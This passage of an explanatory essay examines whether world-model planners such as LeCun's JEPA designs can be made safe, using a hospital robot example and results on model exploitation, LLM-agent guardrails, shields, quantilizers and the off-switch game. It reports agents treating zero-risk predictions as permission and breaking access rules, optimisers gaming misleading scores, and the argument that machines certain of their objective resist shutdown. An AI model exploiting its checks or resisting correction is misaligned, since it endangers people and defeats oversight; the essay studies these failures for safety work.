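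A recall figure depends on the dangerous cases in the test. Careful drives contain very few, so engineers have to stage some, and they will stage the ones they can think of. They also need many, because a model that misses one danger in ten still has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 cases in a test. Even high recall on staged cases may not hold for the plans the planner selects.

### Objective mismatch and early evidence of exploitation

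In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its surroundings from experience and uses it to choose actions. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) asked whether more accurate models make such agents perform better. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of the half-cheetah, a simulated running animal. They then compared each model's accuracy on one-step predictions with the reward an agent earned by planning with it. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert performance, but there was no clear trend when it was measured on data covering the full range of states.

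They then deliberately damaged a cart-and-pole model that earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, using an optimiser to search for changes that lowered the reward without reducing one-step accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the validation data rose slightly. The plans made with the original and damaged models were much alike except at one moment, when a small difference in the predictions led to a very different action.

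An optimiser had to search for this model, so ordinary training may seldom produce one as bad. But it shows that a model can score well on a one-step test and still lead to poor plans. Lambert and colleagues call the general problem objective mismatch. Training improves accuracy across all the data, whereas planning depends most on accuracy at the few moments that decide the outcome. With small datasets, they got better results by giving more weight to data near the best path, but this requires already knowing the best path. Three years later, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still described predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of an agent's actions.

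Much of the early evidence of model exploitation comes from agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try out actions. Wang and colleagues cite the papers on MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, three methods for this setting, which all analyse the difficulty of planning beyond the recorded data. Optimisation there favours plans whose value the model overestimates, often where it has the least data. The COMBO paper also reports cases in which the model's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable to keep the planner away from such plans.

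### How well current models plan

In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported on two preprints from LeCun's research circle. According to the newsletter *TECH-EXTRA*, one proves that the usual kind of world model is guaranteed to recover the true structure of reality only under one specific condition. The other found that current models are brittle. That description fits *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote in May and which tested several models with the same code.

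LeCun also co-wrote the papers that introduced three of those models. LeWorldModel (LeWM) and PLDM are JEPA models that learn their encoder and predictor together. DINO-WM takes its encoder from an existing image model and learns only the predictor. In one task, Push-T, a planner has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. In the other, a simulated robot arm moves cubes.

| Method | Success on Push-T | Success with cubes |
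|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 72% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 86% |
| PLDM | 78% | 62% |
| Imitation of experts, without planning | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | 12% | 4% |

TD-MPC2 plans using learned estimates of reward and value. Maes and colleagues confirmed that their version works when it can gather its own experience, but here it had only recordings of experts. They suspect that it chose actions unlike any in the recordings and that its predictor made errors on them. If so, this is model exploitation in a recent system, and a severe case, since copying the experts succeeded 75% of the time on Push-T with the same data.

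The other planners' success rates are respectable but hold only for scenes like those in training. Maes and colleagues also changed the appearance of Push-T without retraining the models. Success rates in this separate evaluation were much lower even before the change, so they can't be compared with those above.

| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
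| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

Changing the background colour alone cut LeWM's success rate from about half to 6%. Repainting a hospital corridor would be the same sort of change, even though people would still move the same way. Changing the pusher's shape didn't affect PLDM at all, so it would have been hard to guess in advance which changes matter.

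*Flow-JEPA* (2026) shows a similar weakness. In its examples, LeWM completes Push-T and an arm-reaching task when the images are clean but fails when they are noisy. A modified model still succeeds, which suggests that better training can remove some of the brittleness. Maes and colleagues expect improvement to require both new designs and larger models. Their comparison leaves out V-JEPA 2, a much larger model trained on video, so it can't show how much size helps.

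A smaller prediction error may not help planning much either. Maes and colleagues ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, ranging from the experts' recordings to random movements in scenes where everything had changed. Error rose as the settings became less familiar. But within each setting, the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

Cheung and He studied the same question by giving LeWM extra training on Push-T. The first round reduced its one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90% to 94.4%. Four more rounds reduced the error further, but success did not change. Across the fifteen versions of the model they saved after the first round, the correlation between error and success was −0.01. In a task that involved moving between two rooms, the extra training removed 93% of the error but didn't improve planning.

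This evidence is limited. The fifteen versions cover only a 15% range of error, and the larger improvement in the first round coincided with better planning. Cheung and He tested one small model on three simple simulated tasks. The result doesn't contradict the horizon bound, which guarantees safety only when the error is tiny for every action the robot takes. But it does suggest that a hospital shouldn't choose between two reasonably good models by their one-step error.

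Before the extra training, LeWM succeeded every time when the block started in a part of the table that was common in the training data, but only 80% of the time when it started somewhere rare. Training the model on more of the rare positions made no detectable difference to planning there.

Small differences in success rates mean little because the random seed used for evaluation can change the rate by more. Cheung and He evaluated the same model with different seeds and got success rates from 84% to 96% on Push-T and from 58% to 84% with cubes. LeWM and DINO-WM differ by only two points on Push-T.

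*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that a planner that drew its candidate plans at random reached the goal in 67.6% of episodes of a maze task. With the same frozen world models, success was higher when the candidates came from a generator trained on the models' training data. Plans similar to the training data may have given the planner fewer model errors to exploit, but the generator may also have proposed better plans.

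All these figures measure how often the planner reaches its goal, and nobody can be hurt in Push-T. *Stuck in Place* (2026) studies JEPA planners that stall, defined in its pushing tasks as moving less than two pixels without having finished. For a hospital robot, stalling is usually much better than hitting a patient, but a success rate counts both simply as failures. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) comes closer to what a safety test needs because it examines how much worse the planner's choice becomes when noise changes the model's predictions.

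### Predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Zhao and colleagues measured safety directly, though with language models in place of a robot's planner. They used two sets of tasks: digital office work, such as publishing a report without revealing private details, and simulated household chores. An agent proposed an action, and a language model acting as the world model predicted whether the action would break a safety rule. In one version, the agent could request a prediction but didn't have to. In another, a gate checked proposed actions and sent the risky ones back for revision.

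For office work, the safety score starts at 100 and falls with each breach of the limits on tools, data and information. For chores, the table gives the share of runs that the researchers confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Agent | Office safety: no prediction → gate | Office task completion: no prediction → gate | Safe success at chores: no prediction → gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 → 85.10 | 83.63 → 82.41 | 22.98% → 22.36% |
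| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 → 72.20 | 88.07 → 88.16 | 20.38% → 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 → 74.50 | 85.69 → 77.26 | 28.29% → 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 → 78.29 | 89.81 → 85.15 | 27.50% → 26.00% |

With the gate, GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra were safer at office work but completed noticeably less of it. At chores, the gate clearly helped Gemini and clearly hurt GLM. The other two changes are small, and GPT-5.6-Terra's becomes a slight gain if we exclude runs that the researchers couldn't fully assess.

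Optional predictions helped much less. The agents requested predictions in 25% to 47% of office tasks and in at most 16% of chores. In the office tasks, they nearly always changed their next action after a prediction, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one in no more than 20% of cases. Qwen and GLM became slightly less safe at office work when they had the option. Some agents treated a prediction of zero risk as permission. One drafted a compliance report, received a zero-risk prediction and filed the report unchanged. The evaluator found that the run had broken an access rule.

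Zhao and colleagues used recorded runs to test models' predictions up to five steps ahead. The models had high accuracy on these runs but missed many risks. For several but not all models, recall, the share of risks they caught, dropped sharply after the present action, and some recovered at later steps. Predicting the future one step at a time, as LeCun's world model does, did not solve the problem. At the longest horizon, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate with this method than when it judged the later action directly, but it caught fewer of the risks.

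This test is harder in one respect than the task LeCun's planner faces. The predictors were given the situation and the proposed action, but not the actions that came after it, so to predict a breach five steps later they also had to predict what the agent would do in between. A planner already has its next ten moves specified and needs to predict only their effects. The decline in recall therefore probably exaggerates how fast a planner's predictions would deteriorate, though the hospital robot still has to predict what the nurse will do.

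In their most surprising experiment, Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gate's predictions. When they replaced its explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's office safety score rose from 85.10 to 88.56, while its task completion fell from 82.41 to 71.92. When they reversed the predictions, so that the gate passed what it should have blocked and vice versa, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.13 and its task completion fell to 13.67. With reversed predictions, Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.70 for task completion.

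Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents don't use the predictions faithfully. That conclusion seems too strong for the irrelevant text, because the gate still used the original judgement of whether each action was risky. Only the explanation had changed, so the experiment shows that the explanation mattered less than the blocking. With the reversed predictions, the agents probably scored well because they got so little done. A safety score therefore means little without the rate of completed work.

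Three agents received predictions that were verified by first running each proposed action in a sandbox, a copy of the environment. This helped only Gemini, whose office safety score rose to 82.38, about ten points above its score with ordinary predictions. Qwen's and GLM's scores hardly changed.

### What carries over to a planner that minimises a cost

A language-model agent decides how to use the predictions it receives. It can ignore a warning, misunderstand it, or treat the absence of one as approval. LeCun's planner can't do this in its slow mode, because the predicted cost determines which plan it selects. Zhao and colleagues' results on the misuse of predictions are therefore evidence against guardrails that work by advising an agent, and much weaker evidence against LeCun's design. If anything, they support his preference for putting the guardrail inside the planner's objective.

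Low recall is a bigger problem for the planner than for these agents, because a planner that compares thousands of plans tends to pick out the dangerous ones that its model has misjudged. An agent proposes one action, and the gate checks it. Revising a blocked action until something passes is a mild form of search, but the agent isn't otherwise searching for actions that the gate misjudges.

In one household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the strip couldn't be switched off in the simulation. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's output still included the live strip but put the risk at 0.45. That was below the gate's threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

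### Separating bad predictions from bad evaluations

The model in the kettle run represented the hazard but gave it too low a score, so more accurate predictions of where the water would go might have made no difference. Wang and colleagues divide a system's operation into six stages: observation, internal state, prediction, evaluation and planning, action, and feedback. They assign a failure only to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, even if the error then passes through later stages.

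Suppose the hospital robot hits the nurse. If it predicted that she would keep walking and she stopped, the prediction failed. If it predicted the collision but chose the plan anyway because the penalty was too low, the evaluation failed. If it chose a good plan but the brakes responded late, the action failed. In the earlier example, where the encoder can't distinguish an empty wheelchair from an occupied one, the internal state is at fault even if every later stage works perfectly.

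A planning agent can mishandle uncertainty when it predicts outcomes or when it evaluates plans. If the model gives the nurse a 2% chance of stopping and the real chance is 5%, the prediction is wrong. If the model correctly gives 5% but the planner considers only the most likely future, the evaluation is wrong, and retraining the model won't help. In model exploitation, the model makes a wrong prediction and the planner's search favors plans that rely on it. Either improving the model or restricting the search could fix this.

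Wang and colleagues also propose counting only the errors that matter to a decision. An error is decision-critical if it changes which plans the system considers acceptable, which of the safest plans it ranks first, how much risk or margin it predicts, or which action it takes. A ten-centimetre error in the predicted position of a nurse at the far end of the corridor probably changes none of these, but the same error for a nurse 55 centimetres away can make the system accept a plan it would otherwise reject. This measure is much more relevant to the robot's task than an average over all predictions, but it depends on the model, the planner and the cost function, so engineers would have to repeat the measurement whenever any of them changed.

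In their survey of 163 works, they found the least evidence where LeCun's safety claim most depends on it. Few of the experiments they examined measure both how confident a model is about dangerous actions and how risky the plans chosen from its predictions turn out to be. A model can be well calibrated on average (events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time) and still be overconfident about the plans the planner selects. They also found no established procedure for comparing a model's ranking of possible plans with an independent judgement of how each would turn out, and few direct tests of whether a long-lived memory error, such as losing track of a patient who is out of view, leads to harm in operation.

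They say that these gaps describe only the works they selected, and that studies of real machines often record what the machine did but not the steps that led to it. If the hospital robot logged only its route and its collisions, nobody could tell whether it had failed to predict the nurse's movements or had predicted them correctly and accepted the risk of a collision. To find out, the engineers would need its estimate of where she was, the plans it considered, the predicted cost of each, and the commands that reached the wheels.

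## Choosing safeguards that tolerate an inaccurate model

Engineers cannot test the hospital robot's world model on every plan its planner might choose, so the model will still contain errors when the robot starts work. Several safeguards do not need the model to be accurate everywhere, but each relies on a weaker assumption instead, and most make the robot slower.

### Penalising plans on which the models disagree

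For pessimistic planning, engineers usually train several world models on the same recordings, each from a different random start. The models should make similar predictions where there is plenty of data, but their predictions diverge where there is little. Disagreement is therefore a sign that none of them should be trusted, and the planner penalizes it.

Suppose the robot has five models and can either squeeze between a bed and the wall or go round the bed.

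| Plan | Costs the five models predict | Average | Standard deviation | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze through | 9, 10, 9, 28, 9 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 20.5 |
| Go round | 18, 18, 19, 18, 18 | 18.2 | 0.4 | 18.6 |

A planner that uses the models' average prediction sends the robot through the gap, but a pessimistic planner sends it around because one model in five predicts that it will hit the bed.

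Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed a version for agents that learn only from recorded data. They replace the reward r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error after action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A planner that minimises cost would add λu instead. They prove that if u is at least as large as the model's real error for every state and action, and λ is large enough, a policy's real total reward is never below its penalised total in the model. This is the kind of one-sided bound that the safety argument needs.

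The λ in the proof can be very large. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts 1% less than the one before, λ is 99. An estimated error of 0.01 then cancels almost all of the maximum reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand, because they have no u that is provably at least as large as the error. Each of their models predicts a standard deviation along with the next state, and they use the largest of these as u. They say this estimate has no theoretical guarantee but works well enough.

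The penalty also depends on the models' predicted standard deviations rather than on how much the models disagree. At a busy junction, all five models may correctly predict that the nurse could go either way. Their standard deviations are then large, so the robot is penalized even though its models are accurate there. Conversely, five models can each predict a different outcome with a small standard deviation, and the penalty is then small despite the disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement as the usual measure in methods of this type. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that later researchers tried several other measures within MOPO.

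Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve combinations of a simulated body and a set of recordings. It scored higher than the same method without the penalty in eleven of them. In the twelfth, a hopping robot with fairly good recordings, the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9. The penalty helped most in a separate task, where a simulated ant had to run at an angle although its recordings showed it running straight ahead. The ant's average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. These scores measure how well the bodies moved, not how safely, and some varied a lot between training runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied the penalty to world models for real robots.

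With a soft penalty, the robot will still enter an unfamiliar area if the saving outweighs the penalty. MOReL, developed at the same time as MOPO, instead ends the imagined run once uncertainty exceeds a hard threshold, which is similar to the dead ends in Kearns and Singh's learner. Yu and colleagues see a possible advantage in the soft penalty because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar areas. That may be useful for a simulated ant, but a hospital might prefer the hard threshold.

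### When all the models agree and are wrong

Suppose the floor was dry for the whole month that the engineers recorded their data. All five models have learned how the brakes behave on a dry floor. When a cleaner mops the corridor, all five still predict the usual stopping distance. Their disagreement is close to zero, so the robot applies no penalty to the one plan that needed it. Fifty models trained on the same recordings would probably agree just as closely.

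The models may also share an encoder. If the encoder omits a patient from the latent state, every model that uses that state will predict an empty corridor. Search makes this worse because the planner looks for plans with a low predicted cost and little disagreement between models, and a plan can meet both criteria when all the models underestimate its cost by making the same mistake. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations if its uncertainty estimates are unreliable there.

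Training the models on different recordings, or giving them different sensors, should make shared mistakes less common. But engineers who have never thought of wet floors will leave them out of every set of recordings.

### Adding the uncertainty to a safety limit

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to a limit on harm. Their method, CAP, accepts a policy only if

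E[Σ γᵗ(c + κu)] ≤ C

where c is the predicted safety cost at each step, u the estimated model error, κ its weight, γ the discount on later steps and C the most harm the designers will accept. If κu is large enough to cover the model's error, every policy that meets this inflated limit in the model also meets the real limit.

For a small world with separate states, Ma and colleagues give a u that achieves this with probability 1 − δ:

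u(s, a) = √( |S| / 8n(s, a) × ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n(s, a) is how many times the agent has tried action a in state s. With 64 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the agent has to try every action about 7,900 times in every state before u falls to 0.1. That is about two million trials in total, but their experiment in a 64-square world used 15,000. They concede that this penalty can be so strict that no policy satisfies the limit.

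In practice, they use a rougher u and adjust κ after each training episode:

κ ← κ + α(J − C)

J is the real cost of the episode and α sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent went over the limit, κ rises and the agent becomes more cautious. If it stayed under, κ falls, though never below zero.

Across 100 randomly generated grid worlds, CAP never exceeded the limit during training and came close to the best possible reward. The version with no penalty exceeded it most often. In a test on a simulated running animal with a speed limit, CAP exceeded the limit in an average of 1.7 of its 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method without a world model, reached about the same reward but needed 1,000 episodes and exceeded the limit in 108 of them.

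The results were much less impressive when the agent had to learn from images. In a car-racing game where any skid counted as a violation, CAP broke the rule in about 93 of 200 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian did so in about 101 and hardly learned to drive. Fixed values of κ generally did worse in both tasks. Low values led to many violations, and the highest stopped the agent from learning the task.

A hospital could not easily copy the adjustment rule. The rule raises κ only after real violations, which are acceptable in a racing game but not in a hospital corridor. Unless the limit on violations is zero, κ also falls during every period without them. If the hazard is a child who runs out once in 10,000 trips, the robot will spend most of those trips becoming less cautious.

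### Constrained planning and SafeDreamer

CAP is one way of solving a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a starting distribution, a discount factor and a reward R. The constrained kind adds one or more costs, each with a limit b, and asks for the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗR] subject to E[Σ γᵗC] ≤ b

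Designers then state how much harm they will accept, which is easier than choosing a penalty for each collision. A common method finds the penalty, λ, for them. It maximises reward minus λ(harm − b), where b is the accepted limit, and raises λ while harm exceeds b.

However, the limit applies to an average. If a robot does no harm on 99 trips and 100 points of harm on the next, it averages 1 point per trip and would satisfy a limit of 2. The half-metre constraint that LeCun's planner might apply is stricter because it applies to each plan separately.

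*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined constrained decision-making with a learned world model. The paper cites LeCun's 2022 paper as a forerunner, and the planning version of its system is fairly close to his loop. The planner draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions, and the world model predicts the reward and safety cost of each. The planner estimates the safety cost of a whole episode from the average predicted cost per step, and counts a sequence as safe if the estimate is below the limit.

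If enough sequences are safe, the planner keeps the safe ones with the highest predicted reward. If too few are, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, whatever their reward. It then draws new sequences that resemble the ones it kept. After six rounds it carries out the first action and starts again. This planner can always choose an action when the child runs up to the robot, because it falls back on the least harmful plan it has found.

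Huang and colleagues wanted almost no harm, but they set the cost limit at 2 for tasks with camera images. Their learned cost model assigns a small positive cost even to perfectly safe states, so with a limit of zero the planner might reject every sequence. The limit of 2 is still strict, since in a 1,000-step episode a 15-step sequence passes only if its predicted costs total less than 0.03.

They also built a version that doesn't plan when it acts. It trains a policy on imagined experience in the world model, with the cost limit applied during training, and the policy then chooses actions directly. Most of their headline results come from this version, which resembles LeCun's fast Mode-1 more than his planner. Here it is compared with DreamerV3, the system it builds on, which ignores the safety cost:

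| Task | Reward: DreamerV3 | Reward: SafeDreamer | Safety cost: DreamerV3 | Safety cost: SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing without skids | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| Racetrack with barriers | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.36 | 0.43 |

Staying safe reduced the reward by less than 2% in the first task and by 21% in the second. In five navigation tasks with camera images, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier system with the same aim, and its score for safety violations was 94.3% lower. In a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten test runs and learned to wait when traffic ahead was dense, though Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road.

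These good results support LeCun's general idea, but SafeDreamer had help that his proposal doesn't guarantee. The simulator labelled every step with its true safety cost, and the world model learned to predict those labels and to rebuild the camera image. Changing the weight on image reconstruction or the size of the latent state greatly affected how much the system could reduce harm. A JEPA model, which has neither kind of training by default, might not do as well. SafeDreamer also learned each task separately, from its own violations.

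In the same study, Huang and colleagues gave a planner the simulator itself as its world model, so its predictions were perfect and any remaining failures came from the rest of the planner. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short planning horizon and the lack of a critic to estimate later costs.

A constraint on predicted cost gives no protection when the latent state leaves out the hazard, because the predicted cost is then low. The more recent experiments with hot wax (2025) and the maze (2026) are examples. Wang and colleagues list PIGDreamer as a representative study of failures in a world model's state and memory. These failures arise before planning, which is the stage SafeDreamer makes safer.

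### Shields and safe sets

A shield sits between the planner and the motors. It checks each action the planner chooses and, if necessary, replaces it with a safer one. The gate that Zhao and colleagues tested sent a blocked action back for revision, but a shield always has its own alternative ready.

To build a shield, the designers need a set of states called a safe set. None of these states is a failure, and from each one the robot has at least one action that keeps it in the set under every disturbance the designers have allowed for. If the robot starts in the set and the shield permits only such actions, the robot never leaves it.

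Suppose a bed stands 2 metres ahead and the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. The stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the braking:

1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 metres

The robot can stop in time, so it is in the safe set. Its margin, in metres, is

h = distance to the bed − v²/2a = 2 − 1.125 = 0.875

and the safe set consists of all states in which h is zero or more.

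A function like h becomes a control barrier function if the robot can always choose an action that satisfies

h(s[t+1]) ≥ (1 − α)h(s[t])

for some fixed α above 0 and no greater than 1. If h starts at zero or above, this condition prevents it from becoming negative. The value of α determines how quickly the robot may use up its margin. Another half second at full speed would leave the bed 1.25 metres away and reduce h to 0.125. With α = 1 the shield permits this, and the robot brakes hard afterwards. With α = 0.5 the robot has to keep at least half its margin, about 0.44 metres, so it has to start slowing down now.

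The calculation doesn't use the world model, so the shield would still stop the robot in front of the bed even if the model were wrong about every nurse in the building. But the shield does assume a braking rate. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.25 metres to stop and hits the bed. It hits at 0.5 metres per second if it brakes at once, and at 1 metre per second if it first uses the extra half second that the shield allowed.

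Engineers can guard against this by assuming worse brakes than they expect, which limits the speed:

| Braking the shield assumes (m/s²) | Highest speed with 2 metres clear (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 |

They can also measure the brakes directly, by stopping the loaded robot on a wet floor a few hundred times. Measuring one number is much easier than checking a learned model of everything in the corridor.

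The shield also needs other figures, including the delay before the brakes act, the distance sensor's error and people's top speed. A nurse walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second covers another 1.8 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to stop, so 2 metres is no longer enough. A mistake in any of these figures is likely to matter, because a planner designed to save time will often drive as close to the shield's limit as it can.

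Safe sets are also hard to find for anything much more complicated than braking. If a robot is carrying a patient, stopping may not be safe, and nobody can list all the states from which the robot could recover. Ma and colleagues point out that most safe methods with world models assume that the designers already know part of the dynamics or some safe region, and that the methods' guarantees depend on this assumption. A formal proof of the shield would depend on it too. A shield against collisions also does nothing about the fire door.

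### A shield for language-model agents

*From Refusal to Recovery* attempts to carry this method over to agents built from language models. Failure still means something that happens in the world, such as a crash or an overspent budget. But the agent knows the world only through a latent state z, which encodes its recent observations and actions, so the study defines the safe set there:

Ω = { z[0] : some policy keeps D(z[t]) outside F at every later step t }

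F is the set of failures, and D maps a latent state to a state of the world. In the corridor, the safe latent states would be those from which the robot could still avoid hitting anyone.

Nobody can use a formula like the one for braking to compute such a set for a language model, so the researchers trained a small, one-billion-parameter model by trial and error in a simulator. This model estimates how close the agent will come to failure if the agent does its best to avoid failure from now on. When the estimate shows that an action would lead to failure, the guardrail chooses its own action instead.

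In the driving test, the guardrail correctly approved 99% of the actions from which its recovery manoeuvres succeeded, but it identified only 56% of those from which they failed. It overestimated its ability to recover, which is more dangerous than underestimating it because the guardrail then allows actions it can't recover from.

In another test, the agent had to bring a shopping cart under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. The guardrail succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. In a third test, the guardrail advised a simulated driver. Its advice cut the driver's failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%, though it intervened at 62% of the steps. With a driver who followed only urgent warnings, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre each time, so the driving results measure how well the guardrail could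 persuade the driver, not whether it could choose the right manoeuvre.

A single guardrail worked for several agents without retraining and was much safer than the short-sighted alternatives. But it needs a large learned model, and the braking shield is attractive because it replaces such a model with a few measurable numbers. The guardrail also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which the study lists as a limitation.

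### Searching less

The safeguards so far are meant to stop the planner from choosing a bad plan. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard the planner searches instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her proposal, which is called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans porters would choose if they steered the robot by remote control. It ranks these plans by predicted cost and picks one at random from the best fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1).

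If porters choose plan a with probability D(a), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q, because the most it can do is discard all the other plans outside the best fraction. Summing over all plans gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

as long as harm is never negative. Neither the world model nor the cost function appears in this bound. Both could be completely wrong, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still do at most ten times as much harm as the porters.

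The bound therefore covers the specification gap as well as model error. Suppose porters leave the robot blocking the fire door on one trip in 1,000, and the cost function has no term for doors. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 will block the door on at most one trip in 100. A planner that searches for the lowest cost may block it on every trip, if that is the quickest place to stop. With q = 0.001, the bound allows the quantilizer to block it on every trip too, so q has to be large compared with how often ordinary behaviour goes wrong.

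Similarly, a planner that draws n plans from the porters' distribution and takes the best one cannot choose any plan more than n times as often as the porters do. So n limits the harm as well as determining the size of the optimiser's curse, provided that the plans come from the porters' ordinary behaviour. A planner that follows the slope of the cost function has no such limit, because it can reach plans that no porter would choose.

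The robot also has to apply the method to whole trips. If it picks every half-second move separately with q = 0.1, a sequence of ten moves can become up to ten billion times as likely as it would be with porters, which makes the bound useless. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

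Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is the best available. Let k be the average loss in ordinary behaviour that the score omits. If the score omits only bad things, the quantilizer's average omitted loss is at most k/q, and no other method has a better guarantee. The quantilizer has no guarantee if the score can also omit good things without limit, and only plain imitation does in that case. In the corridor, porters often pause to let an anxious patient pass, and the robot's cost function counts this only as delay, so the quickest tenth of their trips will contain few such pauses.

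Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and an agent that maximised the score leaned over and fell. The maximisers exploited the score in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers on the true objective. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee.

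Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to copy the best demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers. In a discussion in Forethought's newsletter, one person replied that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Quantilizing may be easier for a planner, which can draw plans from a model of the porters' behaviour and rank them. But that model is learned too, and if it makes a strange plan a hundred times as likely as it is with real porters, the bound for that plan also grows a hundredfold.

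### Matching the safeguard to the uncertainty

The choice depends on what the designers are unsure about.

| What is uncertain | In the corridor | Suitable safeguard | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations with little data | A ward the robot has rarely visited | Pessimistic planning | All the models make the same mistake |
| Chance events with known odds | A nurse who stops 5% of the time | Constrained planning | The odds are wrong, or an acceptable average hides a disaster |
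| A physical quantity known within a range | Brakes on a wet floor | Shield set for the worst value | The real value is outside the range |
| What the cost leaves out | The fire door | Quantilizer | Porters often do the same thing, or q is too small |

For the hospital robot, a shield against collisions seems the best safeguard to start with, because the harm is serious and the important numbers are easy to measure. Pessimistic planning could then keep the robot out of unfamiliar areas, though somebody would have to drive it through a new ward before it would go there on its own. A quantilizer is the only one of the four that offers any protection against an omission nobody has noticed, but it also prevents the robot from being much cleverer than the porters. That limit is tolerable for deliveries, but LeCun wants his machines to find solutions people haven't thought of.

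Combining the safeguards changes the guarantees slightly. If a shield rejects a fifth of the porters' plans and the quantilizer picks from the best tenth of the rest, a plan can become up to 12.5 times as likely as before, instead of 10 times.

The safeguards can also fail together. If the robot's laser scanner does not register a glass door, every model in the ensemble will miss it, the predicted cost will be low, and the shield will calculate that the way is clear. A quantilizer might still avoid the door, because the porters could see the glass and hardly any of their plans would go through it.

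## Replacing the fixed objective with uncertainty about what people want

Shields, pessimistic planning and quantilizers can limit the damage from a bad cost function, but none of them helps the robot discover that the function is bad. Suppose a nurse presses the stop button because the robot is about to block the fire door. The robot's cost function has no term for doors, so its planner treats the stop only as a delay, and next time it will pick the same spot or a route that avoids the nurse.

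Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective. He wants machines to pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. The robot could then treat the nurse pressing the button as evidence about its goal.

### The off-switch game

A machine that is certain of its objective has little reason to accept correction. Being switched off interferes with almost any task, or as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A person who stops the machine may know something it doesn't, such as that the floor round the corner is wet, but otherwise it can only treat the correction as a mistake.

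In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues turned this argument into a small mathematical model. The opposing view is that a machine will not resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. For this view they cite a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert, presumably LeCun, who ran the company's AI research at the time.

In the game, a robot is considering one action. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Suppose the hospital robot is outside a ward with its doors closed. It thinks there is a probability of 0.8 that the staff want it to go in, which would be worth +10, and a probability of 0.2 that a doctor is examining someone, in which case going in would be worth −20. (These are benefits, so higher is better.)

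- Going in at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Asking a nurse who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.
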